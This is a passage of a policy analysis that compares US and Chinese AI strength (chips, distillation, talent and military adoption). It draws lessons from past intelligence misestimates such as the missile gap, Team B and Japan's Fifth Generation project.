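Epoch AI's more exact calculation puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, each worth nearly four H100s, for a total equivalent to 23 million. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 percent as much compute, or 6 percent using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia. The gap in practice is probably wider because Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips. The gap per dollar is smaller, with Epoch AI estimating that Nvidia's chips perform about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's.

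Past estimates of the same company's output have been much less reliable than this arithmetic suggests. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gave 400,000 as Huawei's reported target. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, then tested an assumption of 800,000 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It considered this very aggressive, at double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000. If so, Kessler's upper limit was too low by a factor of four, and CFR's aggressive assumption was about right.

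Part of the explanation may be that Kessler was describing what China could manufacture. Much of Huawei's output that year used processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. An accurate estimate of Chinese factories' output could therefore have missed most of the chips. A low figure also suited a department that wanted to show its controls were working, although there is no evidence that this influenced the figure.

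The error made little difference to the overall comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. An official using the wrong figure would still have correctly concluded that China could not soon match American compute, but could have been badly misled about whether China had enough chips to equip its military's data centres.

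### Electricity, talent and money

China has plenty of electricity to run its AI chips. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China generated 9.5 million gigawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice the American total. If each H100-equivalent physically in China draws 3 kilowatts, a generous allowance that includes cooling, the 1.8 million in Zakaria's estimate would use about half of one percent of the country's electricity. Even at half that draw, the five big American companies' chips would use about 4 percent of US electricity if all of them were in the United States. Power is already a serious constraint on new data centres in the United States, but it won't be one in China until the country has many more chips.

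US and Chinese AI talent is hard to separate. MacroPolo, a Chicago research group, found that 47 percent of the top AI researchers in its 2022 sample had earned their first degree in China, but 42 percent of the sample worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. The United States has therefore relied on attracting researchers educated in China, its main rival. Stanford's 2026 AI Index suggests that this is getting harder, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

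The same index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That overstates the difference, because Chinese government funds also pay for a good deal. The gap between companies is still very large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI points out that many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from companies that already had the most compute. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, so clever engineers may be less able to make up for the gap than some people expect.

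### Distillation

Developers short of chips can save some of the work through distillation, in which they send questions to someone else's stronger "teacher" model and train their own "student" model on its answers. They can reuse an expensive answer many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

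On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, and that companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection.

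The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. The agencies said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China rejects the US accusation of "malicious" distillation and defends the technique. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes the foreign ministry urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had called distillation a standard way to develop AI. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.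 In the same month, Beijing alleged that American companies train their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and the US agencies acknowledge this. The agencies object to the scale and the evasion. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime.

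How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models matters more to a net assessment than whether it is legal. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have a motive for their account, because if copying explains China's progress, the chip controls look more successful and Chinese engineers look less impressive.

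The technical evidence supports a middle position on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, estimates that MiniMax's and Moonshot's shares came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, an American open model that Lambert worked on used 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert concluded that distillation helps a lot with some skills but isn't crucial overall, and that its effect is hard to express in months.

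*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains why the effect may be limited. Copied answers mostly give a model a start on a new kind of problem. The larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires the model's own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. DeepSeek showed early on that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model without starting from copied examples, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other developers' models, so he knows the method well and has a reason to defend it.

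None of this can be read off a benchmark. Let c be the time Chinese developers need to catch up by copying a released American model, and let s be how far behind they would be on their own. They will use whichever route is faster, so in the simplest case

measured lag = the smaller of c and s.

If copying takes six months, the measured lag will be six months whether China on its own would be eight months or three years behind. A short lag that lasts for years is therefore consistent with either a strong independent rival or a dependent one. The two would behave very differently if American companies stopped selling access to their best models or stopped improving them.

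The closest thing to an experiment came in 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Four months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it in hacking tests, although Z.ai presumably couldn't query Mythos Preview at scale. This is evidence against simple copying. But Z.ai may have learned from weaker American models, as the agencies allege, and Anthropic did release a more restricted version of Mythos, called Fable 5. Lambert also notes that a model can surpass one that helped train it, as a smaller Claude model did with a larger one. So even if China depends on American models, it won't necessarily stay behind.

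The measured lag is still the right figure for some decisions. A bank preparing for attacks that use Chinese open-weight models needs to know when those models will be available, however their developers built them. An official considering whether to cut off Chinese access needs s, but there is no good public estimate of it.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he distinguishes technologies that mainly enrich one industry from general-purpose ones, such as electricity, that eventually change almost every industry. A country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through its economy, which takes decades because firms have to reorganise their work around it. The countries that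 do this best have many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and industry, but not necessarily the most brilliant inventors.

His main historical case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely, helped by engineering schools that trained large numbers of people. If AI works the same way, a six-month lead on benchmarks is weak evidence of who will be richer or stronger in 2045.

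Ding himself has been sceptical of China's prospects, although people often cite this argument in China's favour. In a 2023 article he found that China ranked much lower on measures of adopting technology than on measures of inventing it. The strongest reason to doubt that his theory fits AI is speed. An office can start using a model the same day, without anything like the rewiring that factories needed for electricity. And if AI takes over much of AI research, the leading developer might pull far ahead before diffusion has had time to matter.

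Surveys of adoption don't even agree on which country is ahead. CSIS compared three:

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

They measure different things, so all three could be right. A company counts as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot, even if most of its workers never use it. Microsoft's percentages imply about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese ones, so China is behind per person and far ahead in total. The surveys also don't measure whether AI made anyone more productive, which is the subject of Ding's theory.

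China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. Many of those robots don't use modern AI, but they give Chinese companies a place to deploy it. Beijing also wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes those targets as vague and hard to measure. The United States leads in cloud computing, which makes it easier to deliver new models to many firms at once.

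Chinese open-weight models complicate the comparison further. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, which counts as American adoption but depends on Chinese technology. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that American developers could keep a narrow lead in capability while losing users around the world and, as a result, influence over technical standards.

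### From a better model to a stronger force

Armed forces adopt AI even more slowly. If an army wants a model to watch drone video and suggest targets, officials first have to write a requirement, find money in a budget that may have been settled a year earlier, and sign a contract. Then they need data, such as thousands of labelled images of the enemy's vehicles in snow, under nets and half destroyed. Commercial developers don't have these images, and the army may keep its own on secret networks that don't connect to one another.

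Engineers then have to link the model to cameras, maps and radios, and make it run on a computer in a vehicle with no internet connection. Commanders must write doctrine on who may approve a strike and how much checking the model's suggestions need. Crews have to train with the system, including in exercises where it fails and they find out why, so that they learn when to trust it. They gain nothing from the system if they ignore it, but they will eventually hit the wrong target if they always follow its suggestions.

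A lead of a few months can easily disappear while armed forces put a model into use. If American forces got a suitable model six months before Chinese forces but took five years to put it into wide use, while Chinese forces took four, China would finish six months earlier. Marshall's estimate that military revolutions take about twenty years also suggests that a short lead may not last. So does *Engines of Power* (2023), in which Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how armed forces adopted electricity and concluded that its military effects were broad, slow and largely indirect.

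Cyber operations are the main exception. A hacking unit already works on computers, needs no new vehicles and can test a model against a copy of the target's software, so a six-month lead in models could give it nearly six months of military advantage. The same may become true of other units once an army has connected models to their systems, because replacing a model is much quicker than installing the first one. An early lead in integration could therefore make later leads in models more valuable.

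The best public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from the military's purchasing. CSET examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. Wildeford summarises the study in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, writing that the PLA was seeking AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, including through DeepSeek's models. He also cites an October 2025 report from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, which found DeepSeek's models in use in military and public security settings.

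Requests for proposals show what officers wanted to buy. Some contracts will have produced nothing, and the most sensitive projects presumably never appeared in public. The records are also two or three years old.

In the Jamestown article *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers. In one, members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code. In another, academics at a PLA engineering university proposed small, fast tools for breaking the safeguards of commercial models. Cheung says distillation, the use of one model to train another, is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". At least three of his footnotes seem to cite the wrong papers, so individual findings need checking. GPT-3.5 was years out of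 date by 2026. Cheung attributes such delays to slow publication and thinks the papers show the minimum the PLA can do. They could equally show that the PLA works with old tools, and public sources aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Pentagon publishes more, though mostly about access to AI tools. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a site offering commercial chatbots, to about three million military and civilian staff. Its Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find targets in satellite images and other intelligence, had more than 20,000 users by spring 2025.

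Maven is better evidence of military strength than chatbot access, because people use it for a military task and the Pentagon began the project in 2017. The three million people with access to a chatbot may mostly use it to draft emails. Maven's history also shows how long integration takes. No public source compares what AI has done for the two militaries in exercises or combat, which is roughly the comparison the AI Action Plan asks the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to make.

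### Opposite balances from the same facts

Two competent analysts could accept every figure above and still disagree about who is ahead. In the invented example below, both score each part from −2 (a large Chinese advantage) to +2 (a large American advantage) but weight the parts differently.

| Part | Score | First analyst's weight | Second analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | +1 | 40% | 10% |
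| Compute | +2 | 40% | 10% |
| Electricity | −2 | 5% | 20% |
| Talent | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Industry and robots | −2 | 5% | 40% |
| Military adoption | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Balance | | +1.0 | −0.9 |

The first analyst expects AI to do most AI research within a few years, and therefore thinks the country with the best models and the most chips will improve fastest and that manufacturing is less urgent. The second expects the gains to come over twenty years, as industries and armies reorganise. By then, China may have enough chips to use its electricity. The first would take distillation as evidence that China depends on American models, while the second would take it as evidence that no American lead in models will last.

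An analyst can also change the result by choosing which parts of the industry and which countries to compare, even if the weights stay the same. Rhodium Group divides AI competition into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and scores each from 0 to 4 according to market share. It argues that the usual focus on chips, cloud computing and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. But it compares China with a bloc that includes the G7, Taiwan, South Korea and other partners, because America's lead in chips depends on foreign factories and equipment. If those allies refused to cooperate in a crisis, the American side would look much weaker.

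Marshall's practice of starting with a specific question helps here because it gives a reason for the weights. Someone asking which country could find more flaws in the other's power grid in 2027 should weight models and compute heavily and can almost ignore factory robots. If the question is which country could build more autonomous drones in a long war in 2040, the second analyst's weights fit better, though military adoption should count for far more than 10 percent.

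## Earlier capability gaps: Soviet missiles and Japanese computers

Americans tried to measure rivals' progress in new technologies long before they worried about Chinese AI. In the late 1950s, many believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and in the early 1980s, many believed that Japan might pull ahead in AI. Between these periods, an outside panel accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union. Declassified papers and later events show how accurate these judgements were, but it is too early to judge estimates of Chinese AI in the same way.

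### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had no working ICBM. It relied on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) for retaliation, and Soviet missiles could reach the bombers' airfields in about half an hour.

In November 1957 the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, gave President Eisenhower a secret study called *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). It is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman. In the excerpt in Ruhr University Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957* (1957), the panel warned that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet ICBMs. According to a press account in the CIA FOIA Reading Room, the panel's proposals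 would cost $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years. The whole defence budget was then about $40 billion a year.

The panel's main points reached the press, and the gap became a political issue. John F. Kennedy warned of a coming "missile-lag period" in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*. The following year, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

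The intelligence agencies put their own forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, their joint judgements for the president. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares some of these forecasts with the number of Soviet launchers analysts later concluded had existed.

| Date of estimate | Source of figure | ICBM launchers, 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
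| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
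| | Actual number | 4 | 91 |

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, gives the August 1960 forecasts for 1961. Even the lowest forecast was more than twelve times the real number, and the Air Force's was fifty times the real number.

The analysts had very little direct evidence. Their February 1960 estimate assumed the output of one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end. By April a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. In the August estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies conceded that they relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas and production habits. They also tried to calculate how many missiles Moscow would need to cripple the US Strategic Air Command, but the answer varied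 too much with the assumptions to be useful.

The agencies had so few facts that their estimates depended largely on what they believed about Soviet intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Moscow wanted military superiority and so would build quickly. His Army counterpart argued that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building about 500 missiles on the forecast timetable would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of such an effort, but American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union.

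Soviet air defences shot down one of those planes, a U-2, on 1 May 1960 as it flew to photograph suspected missile sites. The flights over the Soviet Union then stopped. In August the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 earlier U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. Better satellite photographs that summer identified the first launch complexes, and the agencies cut their estimate sharply in September.

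American analysts also explained why they had overestimated the Soviet ICBM force. According to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while developing a smaller model. The analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that mass deployment would follow. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, mostly within reach of Europe, so the Soviet missile threat was mainly to America's allies.

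Most public discussion was also wrong about the American side, because it compared forecasts of Soviet missiles with American missile plans and left out the bombers. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and concluded within about four weeks that the gap favoured the United States. In a later interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

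McNamara thought the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated figures came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Both could be right, because people can sincerely believe what suits their employer. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon treats the case as one of "biased overestimation" in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Random mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, but all of the 1960 forecasts were too high. Still, having an interest in a forecast doesn't reliably show that a service is wrong. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had an interest in doubting its numbers, and their forecasts were the most accurate.

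### Missiles that outlasted the gap

Some of the American build-up began before the correction. After the Gaither report, the Navy drew up plans for nine submarines carrying Polaris missiles instead of three, according to a National Security Council discussion record hosted by ICAAD. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (March 1961), President Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based ICBM.

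Kennedy made that request six months before the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles, but after McNamara had privately rejected the idea of a missile gap. Kennedy wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, because an enemy would then have less reason to launch one. This justified building some submarines and underground missiles even if Moscow had few ICBMs, but it didn't determine how many the US should build.

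The correction did little to reduce the programme. By November 1961 the United States had 600 Minutemen on order. The Air Force wanted to commit to another 600 in the next budget, and McNamara proposed 100. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, officials who had reviewed McNamara's plan told the president that most of them thought even his forces were larger than they could justify on military grounds, particularly given the new intelligence. They also warned that many Americans had come to believe security required ever more missiles.

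McNamara therefore limited the increase without reversing it. In October 1963 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, compared three years of Pentagon plans in a critique that the Office of the Historian has published. The planned number of American missiles had hardly changed, from 1,987 to 2,163 and then 1,972, while the estimated number of fixed Soviet missile targets had fallen from 925 to 550. The main argument for the force had changed each year, from attacking Soviet weapons to limiting damage at home and finally to guaranteeing the destruction of Soviet society. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might simply have chosen the smallest force the services would accept.

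By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers, as McNamara (1967) said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech. He conceded that it would have needed fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. The missile gap made it easier to win support for a larger force and harder to cut that force, though it did not create either programme.

Correcting the mistake was better than continuing to fear an imaginary gap, but it didn't calm the Soviet Union, which was the weaker side. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced that the United States was far stronger, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for his weakness in ICBMs. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, describes Soviet leaders as determined after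 that crisis never again to face the United States from a position of weakness.

### Two underestimates

American estimates have also been much too low. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, CIA analysts circulated a memorandum that still gave the old dates. The people who had the debris evidence and the people who wrote the estimate were evidently not working together closely enough.

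The analysts had underestimated how quickly Moscow could find uranium and organise a crash programme, and they didn't know how much its spies had learned from inside the American bomb project. Their mistake relaxed American policy only briefly. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and that spring officials led by Nitze proposed a large military build-up in a paper known as NSC 68. A low estimate delays a response, but the surprise when it proves wrong can make the response larger or more hurried.

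The second underestimate followed the missile gap. In March 1963 the agencies saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to "outstrip or even match the US" in numbers of intercontinental weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by 1970. By then the Soviet Union had more than 1,200 launchers and more ICBMs than the United States.

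The timing suggests that analysts may have overcorrected. The Soviet atomic test surprised them in 1949, and their forecasts in the 1950s were too high. After that embarrassment, their forecasts in the 1960s were too low. Two reversals are too few to prove overcorrection, and Soviet leaders may simply have changed their plans after the Cuban missile crisis. But an agency that has just been wrong in public has an obvious reason to shift its next estimates in the opposite direction.

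### Team B

The CIA's critics drew their best argument from the forecasts of the 1960s. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, compared American predictions of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviets later built, and found that the predictions had repeatedly been too low. President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence wanted a second opinion, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let three groups of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. The group on Soviet strategic objectives became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and Nitze was one of its advisers.

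Team B thought the agencies had paid too much attention to counting weapons and too little to what Soviet leaders wanted them for. It accused the analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks like their own. Americans mostly saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter war, so the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B inferred from Soviet military writing, Russian history and the size of the build-up that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

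An earlier complaint had been nearly the opposite. In January 1960 senators asked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, whether he had shrunk the missile gap by changing the "yardstick". Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, had told Congress that analysts were now considering what Moscow intended to build as well as what it could build. Critics feared that this would hide a threat, whereas Team B later used judgements about intent to argue that the threat was larger.

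Team B's view of Soviet intent affected how it read technical evidence. It had no proof that the Soviet navy could detect American submarines by means other than sound. It found the absence of such a system hard to understand, and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one in secret. No search could refute that argument, because Team B could take a failure to find the system as a sign that it was well hidden. The Army's intelligence chief had reasoned more soundly in 1960, when he treated the failure to find ICBMs as evidence against a large force.

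Team B's most easily checked claims were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, puts the real number at 235. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, the year Team B wrote its report. A 1989 CIA review found that the government's own analysts had also erred, with all their major estimates from 1974 to 1986 overstating how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces.

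Pipes defended Team B in *Commentary* magazine in 1986. Bush had asked the team to see whether the evidence could support a more threatening interpretation than the official one, not to write a balanced report. The charge of mirror-imaging also had substance, because Soviet generals did write about fighting a nuclear war and the Soviet Union built large numbers of missiles suited to attacking American ones.

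Later interviews partly supported Pipes. In the early 1990s, contractors for ONA questioned former Soviet officers and officials. They found that the armed forces had planned seriously for nuclear war, but that political leaders dreaded it and that Americans had tended to exaggerate Soviet aggressiveness. Team B was right to ask how the Soviets saw the balance, as any net assessment must, but it was wrong to use its answer as a substitute for missing evidence about weapons.

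Team B's effect on policy is hard to isolate. Its conclusions leaked to the press in December 1976, just before Jimmy Carter became president. Pipes, Nitze and others then campaigned against Carter's arms control policy, and several people connected with Team B later worked for Ronald Reagan. But the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also pushed up American defence spending, and would probably have done so without Team B.

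### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent in AI began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These computers were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages. To do this, they would use many processors at once to run logic programs, in which people supply facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. The clearest numerical target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second.

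The best-known assessment of the project was a popular book, *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They warned that Japan could take the lead in the computer industry and called for a national American response. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the technology, but he had also co-founded companies that sold it, so he had a financial interest in what he recommended.

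From the mid-1980s, a US government programme called JTECH made more systematic comparisons by sending panels of American specialists to assess Japanese technology. The panels compared basic research, development and finished products separately, and judged whether each gap was growing or shrinking. This was much better than a single ranking, because a country could be behind in research and ahead in manufacturing. But the panels' first reports came after the main American response had begun.

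The US government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project with the Strategic Computing programme, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA published its plan in October 1983 and expected to spend $600 million over five years. It promised an Army vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over a decade. Japan's government spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, on the Fifth Generation.

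DARPA's leaders used the Japanese project to win support in Congress, but Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, already wanted a large programme to connect advances in chips, computer design and AI. The Japanese announcement probably affected the programme's size and timing more than its content. American computer companies also formed a joint research venture, MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust rules for such ventures. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

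The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had promised. Its last machines reached the lower end of the target for inference speed, but faster logic did not give them common sense or an understanding of speech. Ordinary commercial processors had also improved so fast that few customers wanted specialized machines. A JTECH panel chaired by Feigenbaum himself reported in 1993 that the project had done little to advance AI, although it had trained good researchers and made progress in parallel computing.

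Strategic Computing also missed its most ambitious goals. Its self-driving vehicle reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a test road in 1987, but it was no use to soldiers, and the Army lost interest. DARPA cut back its AI work in the late 1980s, which contributed to a wider collapse in funding known as an "AI winter". The programme had better results in parallel computers and chip design. An exaggerated threat can still lead a government to pay for useful research, though an accurate assessment might have produced just as much.

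Americans were alarmed because they treated an ambitious plan as a forecast. The plan seemed credible because Japan had overtaken American companies in cars and was doing so in memory chips. Those successes came from making known products better and more cheaply, whereas the Fifth Generation depended on solving open research problems. Feigenbaum shared the Japanese researchers' faith in programmed knowledge, which made their plan look more likely to succeed. Japan was a more serious competitor in semiconductors, where its share of the world market passed America's in about 1986.

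### How far the parallels hold for AI

Worst-case reasoning was important in the missile gap and Team B, and it has a respectable defence. McNamara argued in 1967 that a country planning its nuclear deterrent should assume the "worst plausible case", since one failure could be fatal. The danger lies in assuming several bad cases at once. In his 1963 critique, Kaysen noted that the Pentagon's pessimistic calculation required six separate things to go wrong. If each was as likely as not, the chance of all six was

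(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or less than 2 percent.

An AI analyst makes the same mistake by combining the highest estimate of smuggled chips with the longest plausible period for which Chinese companies keep models secret and the fastest plausible adoption by the military. However, Kaysen treated the six surprises as independent in his calculation. If a single secret programme caused several of them, they would be more likely to occur together. An analyst who has evidence of such a programme should present it and not just add up the worst cases.

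As in 1960, some estimators have a stake in the results, now in the Commerce Department and the AI companies. The Army and Navy forecasts of 1960 are a reason not to dismiss such estimates automatically. Several estimators with different interests can be more useful than a single, supposedly neutral one, provided they show their evidence.

A ratio of three to one helped make the missile gap memorable, as a lag in months does for the AI gap today. The lag leaves out as much about AI as the ratio did about the military balance. The American public heard much less about bombers, missile reliability or the Soviet weapons aimed at Europe than about the ratio.

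The biggest difference is that anyone with enough computing power can test many of the best Chinese models. In 1960, analysts couldn't examine a Soviet missile. Independent estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking differed by only a few months. A fiftyfold error like the Air Force's would be very hard to sustain for a public model. Bad estimates of released models should therefore last weeks or months, rather than the four years the missile gap lasted.

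Unreleased models, smuggled chips and military uses of AI are still secret, so large mistakes about them are much more likely. The Commerce Department's apparent underestimate of Huawei's output suggests that these mistakes may not all exaggerate China's strength.

Americans overestimated Japan's Fifth Generation computer project even though its researchers published their work and welcomed foreign visitors, because the dispute was about what the project would achieve in ten years. Similarly, testing a released AI model can settle what it does now, but not whether China will lead in 2030. Forecasts like that are the claims politicians and companies are most likely to use when they ask for money.

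## How knowledge of a rival's position changes the incentive to race

The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap was imaginary, so better information about a rival doesn't always end a race. In some conditions it could speed one up. Political scientists and economists have studied when that might happen, first for weapons in general and later for AI. Their models are much simpler than real countries, but they help explain which facts about a rival should matter and why two officials might draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate.

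### Spirals and deterrence

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, traced the problem to international anarchy, the lack of an authority above states to protect them from one another.

Jervis also described two ways such contests can go wrong. In the spiral model, both sides want only to be safe, but each takes the other's precautions as signs of hostility and adds more of its own. The usual example is Europe before 1914. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article, treats the security dilemma as the rational basis for this model, because even states that seek only security can end up competing fiercely. In the deterrence model, one side does want to expand, and it takes every concession as evidence that it can get away with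 more. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s.

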